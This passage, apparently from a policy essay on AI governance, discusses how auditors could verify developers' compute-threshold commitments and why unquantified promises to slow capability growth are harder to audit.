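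Checking conformity is also enough for models far above a threshold, where an error in the count would not change whether they exceed it. The auditor would only need to confirm that the developer kept its ledger and used the legal definition.

Promises that nobody has yet turned into a quantity are the hardest to audit. Amodei's proposal came with a call for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and the embedded evaluators would confirm that they had. There is no agreed measure of that pace, so evaluators could only check whether companies had taken the steps they announced. If the companies instead promised not to train any model with more than a stated number of operations before a stated date, an auditor could test the promise with the clauses above.
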